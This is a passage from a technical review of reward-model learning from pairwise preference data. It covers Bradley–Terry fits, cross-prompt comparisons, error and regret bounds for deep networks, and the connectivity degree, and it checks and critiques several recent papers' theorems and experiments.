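| 1 | 28% | 30% |
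| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |

To test a learned reward, the researchers drew 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, selected the one with the highest learned reward, and looked up its golden score. This test depends only on the order of the learned rewards, so it cannot detect harm from distortions in their size.

With b = 1 and between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, the classifiers consistently beat the Bradley–Terry network. Their performance also fell less as the noise increased. The Bradley–Terry network was better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In the longer version of the paper, Sun and colleagues also report that the classifiers did better overall on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

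These labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with b times the golden score as the reward, so the result must come from the limited data, the embeddings or the training, not from a wrong model of the annotator. All networks used one default configuration, and tuning might change the comparison.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier's target is easier to learn because the chance of beating a random opponent varies less than the chance of beating a particular one. This explanation is incomplete because both methods learn from the same wins and losses, so any variation that the classifier's target leaves out becomes noise in its labels.

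### Comparing responses to different prompts

The theorem does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that random cross-prompt pairs have at least as many correct labels on average as same-prompt pairs. They assume that rewards within each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt, and that annotators' accuracy rises with the reward gap at a decreasing rate.

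Suppose, for example, that rewards within a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and that b = 1. Annotators then label 72.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. (The paper gives 67.5%, which corresponds to half the correct variance of the reward gap.) If the average reward also varies between prompts, annotators label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly when its standard deviation is 1 and 84.3% when it is 2.

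Labels that are correct more often can carry less information. If responses to one prompt score about 5 higher than responses to another, annotators comparing across the two prompts are right 99.3% of the time, but the information in each label is only 0.007. The label mostly shows which prompt has the higher rewards, which does not help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. With 40,000 labels and b = 1, cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs across both datasets, the six language models and the three types of reward model. To find out why, the researchers ranked ten responses to each prompt by golden score and built pairs from either the middle two or the best and worst. When they used the middle two, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model,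 and switching to cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. Switching made little difference when they used the best and worst.

According to Sun and colleagues, random same-prompt pairs had average reward gaps similar to those of the middle two, which would explain why cross-prompt pairs helped in the main experiment. If rewards are normally distributed, however, the average gap is about 0.25 standard deviations between the middle two of ten, 1.13 between a random pair, and 3.08 between the best and worst. The gap for random pairs would then be closer to that of the middle two than to that of the extremes, but still clearly larger than that of the middle two.

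These results seem to conflict with the advice to compare responses that are close in reward. That advice comes from an upper bound on the error for a single pair, but training a network on one pair also changes its estimates for others. As with linear rewards, a clear difference between two responses can be more informative about the underlying function than a near tie.

The benefit may not carry over to human annotators. A golden reward model can score a recipe and a poem on one scale, but a person may have no clear basis for comparing them. The golden model's scale may also be partly arbitrary. If it was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its offsets between prompts come from the form of the network rather than anyone's judgment, and the cross-prompt labels in these experiments reproduce those offsets.

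## Reward error and regret of deep networks (2025 to 2026)

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound two quantities that the theorem of Sun and colleagues does not: the error in the rewards of all the responses a policy could choose, and the regret of choosing the response with the highest score.

In this setting, a prompt is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and every prompt has the same K possible responses. The true reward of each response is an unknown function of the prompt, with smoothness β. A ReLU network takes the prompt as input and returns K rewards, which must sum to zero.

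The link is a general comparison function g(y, u), which gives the probability of outcome y when the first response's reward exceeds the second's by u. A positive y means the judge prefers the first response. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are special cases, and the definition also allows ties. The theorems require the logarithm of g to be bounded, to change at a bounded rate as u changes, and to curve downward at a rate of at least κ. Under Bradley–Terry, κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over all possible reward gaps, where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first response.

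### Stochastic error and approximation error

Training selects the network with the highest likelihood on the sample among all networks of a given size. On new data, its expected log-likelihood per comparison falls short of that of the true reward by at most

2 × stochastic error + approximation error.

The stochastic error is the largest difference, over all networks of that size, between the log-likelihood on the sample and its expected value. The approximation error is the shortfall of the best network of that size. As in the proof of Sun and colleagues, a larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the stochastic error.

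Ignoring logarithms, the stochastic error is of order width × depth × √(K/n). A network of fixed width whose depth is proportional to M, again ignoring logarithms, can come within order M^(−2β/d) of the true reward. The two errors balance when M = n^(d/(2d+4β)), and both are then of order n^(−β/(d+2β)). With ⌊β⌋ for β rounded down, Luo and colleagues therefore prescribe

width = 114(⌊β⌋ + 1)² d^(⌊β⌋+1),

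depth = 21(⌊β⌋ + 1)² M log₂(8M).

Only the depth grows with the number of comparisons, because the number of weights is proportional to the depth but rises with the square of the width. For d = 10, β = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, M is 32, and the formulas give about 48,000 layers of a million units each.

The main estimation theorem adds up the squared errors in the K rewards and averages the sum over prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

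squared reward error ≤ (C/(κλ₂)) [√K (⌊β⌋ + 1)⁴ d^(⌊β⌋+1) (ln n)² n^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)],

where λ₂ is the spectral gap of the comparison graph on the K responses.

The bound is much too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. The same example has two responses, rewards between −2 and 2, and the Bradley–Terry link. The bound's first term is then about 76 million times C, although the squared error cannot exceed 32. Halving that term takes 128 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithms.

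The exponent is also only half that of the minimax rate for squared error, n^(−2β/(d+2β)), because the proof is loose in two places. It treats the noise as equally large for all networks, although the noise matters less for networks close to the truth. It also treats the shortfall in likelihood as proportional to the error in the rewards. In fact, the expected likelihood is flat at its peak, so a small error lowers it roughly in proportion to the square of the error.

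### Why a good likelihood is not enough

To get from the likelihood to the rewards themselves, the proof uses two inequalities, as Shah and colleagues did for item scores:

shortfall in likelihood ≥ κ × data-weighted squared error ≥ κλ₂ × squared reward error.

The second inequality is useful only if λ₂ is well above zero, so Luo and colleagues assume that it stays above a positive constant.

They illustrate the problem with four responses. Judges compare response 1 with 2 and response 2 with 3 equally often, but compare 3 with 4 only once. Suppose there are 1,001 comparisons, and the network overstates response 4 by 2 relative to the others. The data-weighted squared error is only 0.004, while the squared reward error is 3. The factor 1/λ₂ is about 750 here and grows in proportion to n (the paper gives twice this value). The bound on the reward error therefore gets worse as comparisons among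 the first three responses accumulate, even though the predicted preferences improve. The same lack of coverage made the greedy policy fail in the example with one lucky win.

### Connected overall, disconnected on every prompt

The Laplacian in this assumption pools the comparisons from all prompts, which can hide a serious lack of data on individual prompts. Suppose a developer has a short, a medium and a long answer to every prompt. Half of the prompts ask for advice, and judges compare only their short and medium answers. The other half are factual questions, and judges compare only their medium and long answers. The pooled graph is connected and has a spectral gap of 0.5, where the maximum is 1. Yet the data don't determine the difference in reward between the short and long answers to any single prompt.

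Suppose that the true rewards on requests for advice are 0 for the short answer, −1 for the medium one and 1 for the long one, and that the network estimates 1, 0 and −1. The gap between short and medium is 1 in both cases, so the network predicts the observed comparisons perfectly. But it picks the short answer, whose true reward is 1 less than the long one's. If the network is exactly right on the factual questions, the squared reward error averages 3 over all prompts. The two inequalities then imply a shortfall in likelihood of at least 1.5κ, but the actual shortfall is zero.

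The proof fails because it weights the errors on every prompt by the overall shares of comparisons, which is correct only when the choice of pair does not depend on the prompt. Smoothness can't fix this unless the two kinds of prompt are close together in the feature space.

The proof would work under the stronger assumption that, for nearly all prompts, the Laplacian computed from that prompt's probabilities of comparing each pair has a spectral gap above a fixed positive constant. A developer can meet this condition by drawing the pair at random for every prompt. One comparison per prompt is then enough, because smoothness lets the network combine information from similar prompts.

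### A fixed list of responses

The theory fits problems with a short, fixed list of responses, such as choosing one of five prepared replies to a customer, but it fits language models poorly because they write new responses to each prompt. "Response 1" to a question about cooking and "response 1" to a question about law are unrelated unless somebody defines the categories, as with the short, medium and long answers.

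Even with such categories, the network in this theory takes only the prompt as input. It can learn that short answers to factual questions are usually good, but it can't detect a mistake in a particular short answer. Sun and colleagues' network also takes an embedding of the response, so it can score responses that are not on any list.

The bound would be useless if every possible text counted as a separate entry on the list of K responses. The spectral gap λ₂ is at most 2/(K − 1), so the factor √K/λ₂ grows at least as fast as K^1.5. Increasing K from two to 1,000 multiplies the first term of the bound by at least 22,000, even if judges compare all pairs equally often.

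### From reward error to regret

For one prompt, let A be the best response and B the one with the highest estimated reward. With r̂ for the estimate, the regret is

r(A) − r(B) = [r(A) − r̂(A)] + [r̂(A) − r̂(B)] + [r̂(B) − r(B)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative because the network ranks B first. The regret is therefore at most the sum of the errors on A and B, and so at most twice the largest error on that prompt. Its square is at most twice the sum of the squared errors. If E is the squared reward error averaged over prompts, it follows that

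average regret ≤ √(2E).

This argument needs no assumption about how close the responses are. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, quote the corresponding bound for classification. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, quote one for doctors choosing among a fixed set of treatments, with patients in place of prompts.

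Without further assumptions, Luo and colleagues prove only that regret is at most of order E^(1/3). For E = 0.001 and constants of 1, that is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for E^(1/2). Their proof splits the prompts by whether the estimation error exceeds a threshold. For prompts above the threshold, they bound the regret by its largest possible value, although it can't be much larger than the error.

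When the class of functions is too simple, minimizing the reward error can lead to worse choices than necessary. In an example from Qian and Murphy, restated for prompts, each prompt is a number x drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Its two responses have rewards (x − 1/3)² and −(x − 1/3)², so the first is always at least as good. Among straight lines, the one with the smallest squared error gives the first response a reward of 4/9 − 2x/3 and the second the negative of that. The first reward is below zero for x above 2/3, so the model picks the worse response on a sixth of the prompts. Constant rewards of 1 and −1 would have a larger error but never lead to a wrong choice. A large enough network avoids this problem because it can approximate the curved reward.

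### The margin condition

Regret can shrink faster if the best response is rarely almost tied with another. Let p be the probability that a judge prefers the best response to a given alternative. Luo and colleagues assume that, for every t between 0 and 1,

share of prompts with p − 1/2 ≤ t is at most c t^(α/(1−α)).

The condition has no effect when the margin exponent α is 0, and it excludes nearly all close calls as α approaches 1. If p is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the condition holds with α = 1/2 and c = 2, so the best response wins at most 55% of the time on 10% of the prompts. At α = 2/3, the limit on the share of prompts that are close calls is proportional to t².

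Under this condition, the paper bounds regret by a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). A standard argument that splits the prompts by whether their regret exceeds a threshold t gives a better exponent.

1. On some prompts the regret is positive but at most t. The best response must then be within t of another response. Under Bradley–Terry and similar links, the share of such prompts is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). Each adds at most t, so together they add at most a constant times t^(1/(1−α)) to the average regret.
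2. On the other prompts with a wrong choice, the regret R is above t, so R is less than R²/t. Since R² is at most twice the sum of the squared errors on the prompt, these prompts add at most 2E/t.
3. The two contributions balance when t^((2−α)/(1−α)) is of the same order as E. The average regret is then at most a constant times E^(1/(2−α)).

Qian and Murphy prove the same exponent, in a different form, for any finite number of treatments. This exponent is larger than that of Luo and colleagues for every α below 1, so it gives a smaller regret bound when E is small. If the best response is always at least ε better than the next, step 1 contributes nothing for t just below ε, and regret is at most 2E/ε.

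The next table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve the regret bound when d = 10 and β = 2. It uses the paper's rate for the reward error, n^(−1/7), and ignores logarithms.

| Margin exponent α | Exponent of E in the paper | Exponent from the standard argument | Extra data, paper | Extra data, standard argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.1 million times | 16,384 times |
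| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 16,384 times | 1,448 times |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 338 times | 208 times |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 1 | 128 times | 128 times |

The figures in the last column would fall to their square roots (128, 38, 14 and 11) with the minimax rate for the reward error, n^(−2/7).

Even faster rates are possible when the error is small on each prompt with high probability, not just on average. Audibert and Tsybakov show that for such estimators the second contribution decreases exponentially as t grows. The exponent of E then becomes 1/(2 − 2α), which is 1 at α = 1/2. The theorems for reward networks bound only the average squared error, so a network could still make its largest errors on a small group of prompts.

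Under the margin condition, Luo and colleagues also show that the share of prompts on which the policy makes a wrong choice is at most a constant times the average regret raised to the power α. At α = 0 the bound gives no useful limit, because a policy can choose wrongly on almost every prompt and still have very little regret if all the responses are nearly tied.

### What clear preferences do and do not improve

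Luo and colleagues describe the margin condition as an assumption about the quality of the comparison data, which developers can check from estimated win probabilities, rather than an assumption about the unknown reward. But with a known link, the two kinds of assumption are almost the same, and they translate one into the other in the paper. The condition is also hardest to check where it matters, at win probabilities p near 1/2. Finding the share of prompts with p within 0.01 of 1/2 requires estimates of p with errors smaller than 0.01.

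The condition concerns the prompts on which the policy will choose responses, so deleting close pairs from the training data does not move the responses to those prompts further apart.

Large gaps can also make the rewards harder to estimate. If reward gaps under Bradley–Terry range up to 2, κ is 0.105. Doubling all the rewards makes close comparisons rarer, but it lowers κ to 0.018, which makes the factor 1/κ in the bound on the squared reward error six times as large. The improvement in the regret exponent holds for a given reward error E, but clearer preferences may also change E.

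### Two simulations

Luo and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with uniformly drawn ten-dimensional prompts and two responses. The first response had reward 2 sin(4v), where v is a randomly weighted sum of the sines of the ten prompt features, and the second had the negative of that reward. They generated labels from both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, with 16,384 comparisons for training, 8,192 for validation and 16,384 for testing.

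The first experiment varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 and its depth from 3 to 13, and repeated each combination 50 times. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose again. Many sizes came close to the lowest regret, which suggests that developers don't need to know β to choose a good network. Two other reward functions gave similar results. These results support the trade-off between the two kinds of error, but not the formulas for width and depth, which give depths thousands of times greater than any tested.

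In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues used a network of depth 4 and width 64 and made some of the training and validation labels ambiguous. For 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, and they kept the test data clean. As the share of ambiguous labels rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. The researchers conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples.

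The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that removing careless labels helps if developers can identify them. The replaced labels are coin flips on average, whatever the true rewards are. When they make up 80% of the data, the information from an evenly matched pair falls to (1 − 0.8)², or 4%, of its usual value, whereas deleting them would leave 20%. Labels for genuine near ties are different because they still depend on the true rewards.

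The experiment doesn't vary the margin exponent either. The simulated reward gap crosses zero at a steady slope, so the share of test prompts with a gap below t is roughly proportional to t, which corresponds to α = 1/2 at every noise level. All comparisons are between the same two responses, so the spectral gap is always 2, its maximum, and neither experiment tests the connectivity assumption.

### A network plus a score for each item

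A later model combines a network with the oldest approach, a separate score for each item. In *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the reward of item j in a particular comparison is

u_j + f(x),

where u_j is the item's own score and x is a list of d features of that item in that comparison. A network estimates f, and maximum likelihood fits the scores and the network together. In tennis, u_j is a player's lasting strength, and x can include age, recent form and the playing surface. On a leaderboard of language models, x could describe the length and formatting of each response, so that u_j measures quality apart from style.

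The model allows cycles between items when their features change. In an example from the paper, players a, b and c have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and age adds 3 at 25 but nothing at 20 or 30. When both are 25, a has a 73% chance of beating b. At 25, b has a 98% chance of beating c at 20. But c at 25 has a 73% chance of beating a at 30. Each player has a single reward at any age, so the model can't represent a cycle among responses whose features stay fixed.

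The scores and the function f are identifiable if the comparison graph is connected, f is continuous and averages zero, and the features vary independently of which items meet. This last condition rules out the problem with the short, medium and long answers. It also excludes features that never change for an item. A player's height, for example, could count as part of u_j or f(x), and no match result would show which is right.

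With N items, Luo, Fang and colleagues bound both the data-weighted error in the item scores and the root-mean-square error in f by a constant times

(ln n)² [n^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(N/n)].

These errors are unsquared, so the first term corresponds to a squared error of n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms. The formulas for the network's width and depth are the same as in the 2025 theorem, but the new proof doubles the exponent. The second term is the usual error from estimating N separate scores. The first term dominates once n is above about N^(1+2β/d).

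The theorem assumes a random comparison graph in which the typical number of comparisons per item grows at least as fast as some power of N, whereas theories without features require only a power of ln N. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global maximum of the likelihood, and it doesn't bound the error for the worst item. In simulations with two features, both errors fell as the graphs became denser. Smoother functions f also reduced the errors, but the benefit leveled off, as expected once the item scores account for most of the error.

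Luo, Fang and colleagues then fitted the model to 21,385 men's professional matches among 389 players, with 66 features per match. They trained it on matches up to June 2023, tuned it on matches from the following year, and tested it on matches from June 2024 to July 2025. The table shows the share of winners each model predicted correctly, averaged over 30 runs.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
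| One score per player (Bradley–Terry) | 60.7% |
| Player scores and linear effects of the features | 63.4% |
| Network without player scores | 63.8% |
| Player scores and network | 64.6% |

Most of the improvement over Bradley–Terry comes from the features. Adding player scores to the network contributes another 0.7 percentage points. The combined model's predicted probabilities have an average squared error of 0.218, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

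The theorem does little to explain this performance. With 66 features and β = 2, the first term of the bound is 0.75 before the constant and logarithmic factors, and halving it would take about 34 billion times as many matches. The second term is only 0.13. Several features, including height and handedness, also don't change during a player's career, so the data can't fully separate a player's own score from the effects of those features. This affects any ranking by u_j alone, but not the predictions.

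## Connectivity for any class of reward functions (2026)

The guarantees for reward models so far assume a true reward and describe how well comparisons recover it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) instead study which reward a Bradley–Terry fit converges to, whatever process produced the pairs, and how much data it takes to get there. The amount of data depends on the connectivity degree, a number that extends the spectral gap from item scores to any class of reward functions.

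### The preferences in a dataset

For a given prompt, let P(A, B) be the probability that a data point has A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. The preference distribution assigns to each pair

ω(A beats B) = P(A, B)/(P(A, B) + P(B, A)).

If a developer picks the pairs and judges then choose between the two answers, ω is the probability that a judge prefers A. It also has a meaning when nobody judged the pair, for example when a developer puts expert answers on one side and a language model's answers on the other.

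This distribution has the Bradley–Terry form if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(A, B)/P(B, A) = h(A)/h(B)

for every pair in the data. The reward is then ln h. An equivalent condition is that P(A, B) equals h(A) times a factor that stays the same when A and B trade places.

One way to meet the condition is to draw the two responses independently, the preferred one from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one from p₋. Then

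P(A, B) = p₊(A) p₋(B) = [p₊(A)/p₋(A)] · p₋(A) p₋(B).

The last product is the same in both orders. This proves that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly with reward ln(p₊/p₋), up to a constant for each prompt, which is the result used earlier for best-of-N data. Suppose A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the preferred responses and 20%, 30% and 50% of the rejected ones. Their rewards are ln 3 = 1.10, 0 and −1.61. A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 5 to 1. A beats C at 15 to 1, the product of the other two odds, as the model requires.

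The paper's converse is weaker, since any preference distribution of Bradley–Terry form could have come from independent draws, but the actual data need not have. When a judge who follows Bradley–Terry compares two random responses, the winner and the loser depend on each other, because a poor response that wins was probably compared with an even poorer one. The condition on P still holds, but ln(p₊/p₋) is the wrong reward. With only two responses and a true gap of 1, A makes up 73% of the preferred responses and 27% of the rejected ones, so the formula gives 1 for A and −1 for B, a gap of 2. The classifiers that Sun and colleagues train on individual responses estimate this log ratio, so their reward gaps match those of a Bradley–Terry fit when the draws are independent, but generally not when a judge picks the winner.

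This matters for the diagnostic the paper proposes, which tests whether preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. With enough data, this test would reject ordinary judged comparisons even if Bradley–Terry were exactly right. Testing the condition on P directly would avoid this problem, but it requires repeated judgments of the same pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) points out that usually at most one labeler judges each pair, so every observed preference is 0 or 1.

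### Winners made by editing losers

Editing is the paper's example of a process that can break the Bradley–Terry form. Suppose an editor turns a response B into A with probability T(B → A), and the developer records the edited version as preferred. Then P(A, B) = p₋(B) T(B → A), and the condition for Bradley–Terry becomes

π(B) T(B → A) = π(A) T(A → B), with π = h · p₋.

This is detailed balance, the property that makes a random walk reversible, and Hamilton and colleagues list it as one of the equivalent ways to state the Bradley–Terry model. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) gives a way to check it without knowing π. If the editor can turn any response into any other, it is enough to check that, for every set of three responses, multiplying the probabilities around the loop gives the same result in both directions.

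A sensible editor can easily fail this check. Suppose answer A is vague, B is long and C is blunt, and the editor always fixes the most obvious flaw. Adding detail to A usually produces B, cutting B usually produces C, and softening C usually produces A. If each answer is edited into the next one in this cycle 80% of the time and into the previous one 20% of the time, the product of the three probabilities is 0.512 in one direction and 0.008 in the other. With equal numbers of each original, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 80% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every pair.

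If an editor only improves responses, the original never beats its edited version, so no finite rewards maximize the likelihood. The same problem occurs with best-of-N pairs from a single batch.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Training still produces a reward when the model is false. If the two orders of each pair are grouped together and the fitted reward predicts that A beats B with probability p̂, the pair's expected loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between ω and p̂, as in the theorem of Sun and colleagues. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model that minimizes the average KL divergence over the compared pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

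If the data have the Bradley–Terry form and the class contains the right reward, every divergence can be zero, and the weights do not affect the limit. Otherwise the weights can determine which response gets the highest reward. Xing (2026) gives an example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* in which judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but if judges compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. If judges with the same preferences compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A's fitted reward is 0.09 higher than B's.

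In Xing's version of the example, A is the best response by a clear margin, but judges are too inattentive to notice most of the difference. Real votes may have similar problems, since Xing finds cyclic patterns in Chatbot Arena votes beyond what sampling noise would produce.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) makes the scores independent of how often each pair is compared. Its method converts the preference probabilities for all pairs to log-odds and finds the scores whose differences come closest to them, weighting every pair equally. In Xing's example, this gives 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B, so B still ranks first.

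How often each pair appears also matters when judges follow Bradley–Terry but the class of reward functions is too small. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves this for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy can reverse preferences or earn less reward than the policy it started from. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits the excess loss of any reward model into a part due to distinctions that the embedding discards and a part due to preferences that no single score can represent, and more comparisons remove neither part.

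### Same reward error, different probability error

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar checked the convergence result in a simulation with 16 items that served as both prompts and responses. The true reward, which lay between −1 and 1, was the similarity between two items' vectors after a small neural network had transformed them. One dataset followed Bradley–Terry exactly. For the other, the researchers picked sets of three responses, A, B and C, and raised the probabilities of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, so the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same.

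| Comparisons | Reward error, true model | Reward error, false model | Probability error, true model | Probability error, false model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward errors fall together, and their difference in the last row is within the variation between runs. The error in predicted preferences stays much larger under the false model because no reward can reproduce the loops.

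The simulation confirms that training converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't show that fitting a false model is harmless, because the researchers built the violation so that the closest model had the true reward. In Xing's example, the closest model has the wrong order, and a fit would converge to it just as reliably.

### The connectivity degree

The speed of convergence depends on whether the compared pairs can tell the candidate rewards apart. Take two reward functions f and g from the class, and let D = f − g. The connectivity degree λ is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

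(average of (D(A) − D(B))² over the compared pairs) / (variance of D across test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts).

When λ is small, some pair of reward functions agrees on nearly all comparisons in the data but disagrees on the test responses, so the data provide little evidence about which of the two is right. The definition of λ does not involve the labels or the true reward.

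With one score per item and a test distribution that is uniform over d items, D is a list of d numbers, and we can take it to sum to zero. The numerator is DᵀLD, where L is the Laplacian, and the variance is the sum of the squares of D divided by d. The smallest ratio is therefore

λ = dλ₂,

which is the spectral gap times the number of items. For the earlier graphs on ten items, this gives 2.2 for the complete graph, 1.1 for the star and 0.11 for the path.

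For linear rewards, D = w·φ for some list of weights w. The numerator is wᵀSw, where S is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data. The denominator is wᵀVw, where V is the covariance matrix of the features across test responses to the same prompt. The connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of V^(−1/2) S V^(−1/2). If the test features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this is the smallest eigenvalue of S.

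In the earlier example, the reward depends on the number of correct facts and the length in pages. If half of the comparisons test each feature, λ is 0.5. If only ten of 1,000 comparisons test length, λ is 0.01. But if the test responses to each prompt all have the same length, errors in the weight for length no longer matter, and λ rises to 0.99, while the smallest eigenvalue of S alone is still 0.01.

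The definition also detects a problem that a pooled spectral gap can miss. In the example where judges compared short with medium answers on some prompts and medium with long answers on others, the pooled graph had a gap of 0.5. If the class lets rewards differ freely between the two kinds of prompt, two reward functions can agree on every compared pair but disagree about the answer that judges didn't compare on a given prompt, so λ is 0.

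As with the coverage coefficient, enlarging the class of reward functions can worsen connectivity but never improve it. For the class of all possible functions of the text, connectivity is 0 whenever the test set includes a response that nobody compared. A positive value therefore always depends on an assumption about how the rewards of different texts are related.

The definition extends to test pairs that are not independent draws if the denominator becomes the average of (D(A) − D(B))² over the test pairs. For independent draws, this average is twice the variance, so connectivity values are half as large as under the original definition. With this denominator, a dataset tested on its own pairs has a connectivity of 1.

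In 2023, Zhan and colleagues used a closely related ratio for comparisons of single actions in a sequence. They divided the squared error in the gap between an optimal action and a random one by the squared error on the compared pairs, and took the largest value over the class. This ratio is the inverse of a connectivity degree with g fixed at the true reward. The newer definition lets both functions vary, so it is more pessimistic but can be computed without knowing the true reward.

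### From connectivity to accuracy

The estimation theorem assumes that the data have the Bradley–Terry form with reward r, that the class contains r, that all rewards in the class lie between −B and B, and that training finds the lowest loss on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the reward gaps of independent test pairs is at most

(C/(λc)) [R + M √(ln(2/δ)/n)].

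Here c is the information p(1 − p) at the largest possible gap, 2B, and M = ln(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest possible loss on one comparison. R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how closely its reward gaps can match random signs on the sample.

The proof first uses R and M to bound the gap between the sample loss and its expected value for all functions in the class at once. This limits how much worse than r the fitted reward can be. The rest of the proof uses the same two inequalities as Luo and colleagues, with c in place of κ and λ in place of the spectral gap. If the class does not contain r, the bound has two extra terms that do not shrink with more data, one of which is also divided by λ.

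The bound falls no faster than 1/√n, compared with 1/n for linear rewards, because the first step has the same weakness as the proof of Luo and colleagues. The bound is also loose. In the simulation with 16 items and 131,072 comparisons, λ is about 1.6. With the constants from the proof and δ = 0.05, the term with M alone gives about 6, whereas the measured reward error of 0.10 suggests a squared error in the gaps of about 0.02.

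A second theorem turns this into a bound on ranking accuracy. A pair can be in the wrong order only if the error in its reward gap is at least as large as the true gap, which the paper calls the margin. If E is the average squared error, at most a share E/k² of pairs can have an error of k or more. So for every k > 0,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − E/k².

Suppose the true gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and E is 0.01. The best choice of k is 0.34, which guarantees 74% accuracy. If the errors were normal, the actual accuracy would be about 98%. Quadrupling λ divides the bound on E by four, and with E = 0.0025 the guarantee rises to 84%.

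Doubling every true gap would have the same effect if E stayed at 0.01. But larger gaps also make the rewards harder to estimate, as with the margin condition, and here the added difficulty outweighs the benefit. The theorem therefore gives a better guarantee for rewards that keep close responses apart without widening the overall range.

The researchers tested this by replacing the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order and within the same range. With 16 responses, the smallest gap became 0.125. The networks trained on the new rewards were clearly more accurate when data were scarce, especially on the pairs whose rewards had been closest, and the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

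### Easy and hard rejected responses

The next simulation kept the true reward fixed and varied which responses appeared as rejected. The researchers drew the rejected response with probability proportional to e^(ar) and the preferred one with probability proportional to e^((a+1)r), so the log ratio of the preferred probability to the rejected one was always r plus a constant. Pairs are easy when a is negative, because the rejected response is usually poor, and hard when a is large and positive, because both responses are usually good.

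| a | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated connectivity | 0.03 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

These estimates are about twice what the definition gives, apparently because the formula behind them counts each pair in both orders. By the definition, an even spread of comparisons over 16 responses has a connectivity of 2.1. The doubling doesn't affect the comparison between settings. Connectivity peaks at a = −0.5, where the preferred responses lean towards high rewards exactly as much as the rejected ones lean towards low rewards, so the data cover the whole range. At either extreme of a, nearly all the rejected responses come from one end of the reward range.

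Settings with low connectivity reliably had poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The paper attributes this to the worst-case definition of connectivity. A low λ means the data leave some reward functions in the class hard to learn, and the true one may not be among them.

For neural networks, the researchers estimated λ by training two networks, f and g, together to minimize the ratio. The ratio for any pair found this way is an upper bound on λ, so the true value may be lower. Repeated estimates varied by at most about 10% for a between −4 and 4, but by 96% at a = −16.

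The researchers also searched for the distribution of rejected responses that maximizes λ and compared it with a uniform one. The distribution they found raised connectivity at every scale of the true reward but improved accuracy only when the rewards were large. When the rewards were small, the responses were too close to rank reliably, even with a better spread of pairs. Developers can't use the method directly because it requires drawing the preferred responses in a way that depends on the true reward.

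### Four real datasets

The paper then measures connectivity on four preference datasets. UltraFeedback is a general instruction-following dataset, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus more on safety, and SHP comes from Reddit discussions. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs, using fixed embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four rewards on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with new labels from a Skywork reward model.

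| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The researchers conclude that a good reward model needs both connectivity and margin. SHP has a smaller margin than the two safety datasets but beats them because it covers the test comparisons better. UltraFeedback beats SHP because its margin is larger.

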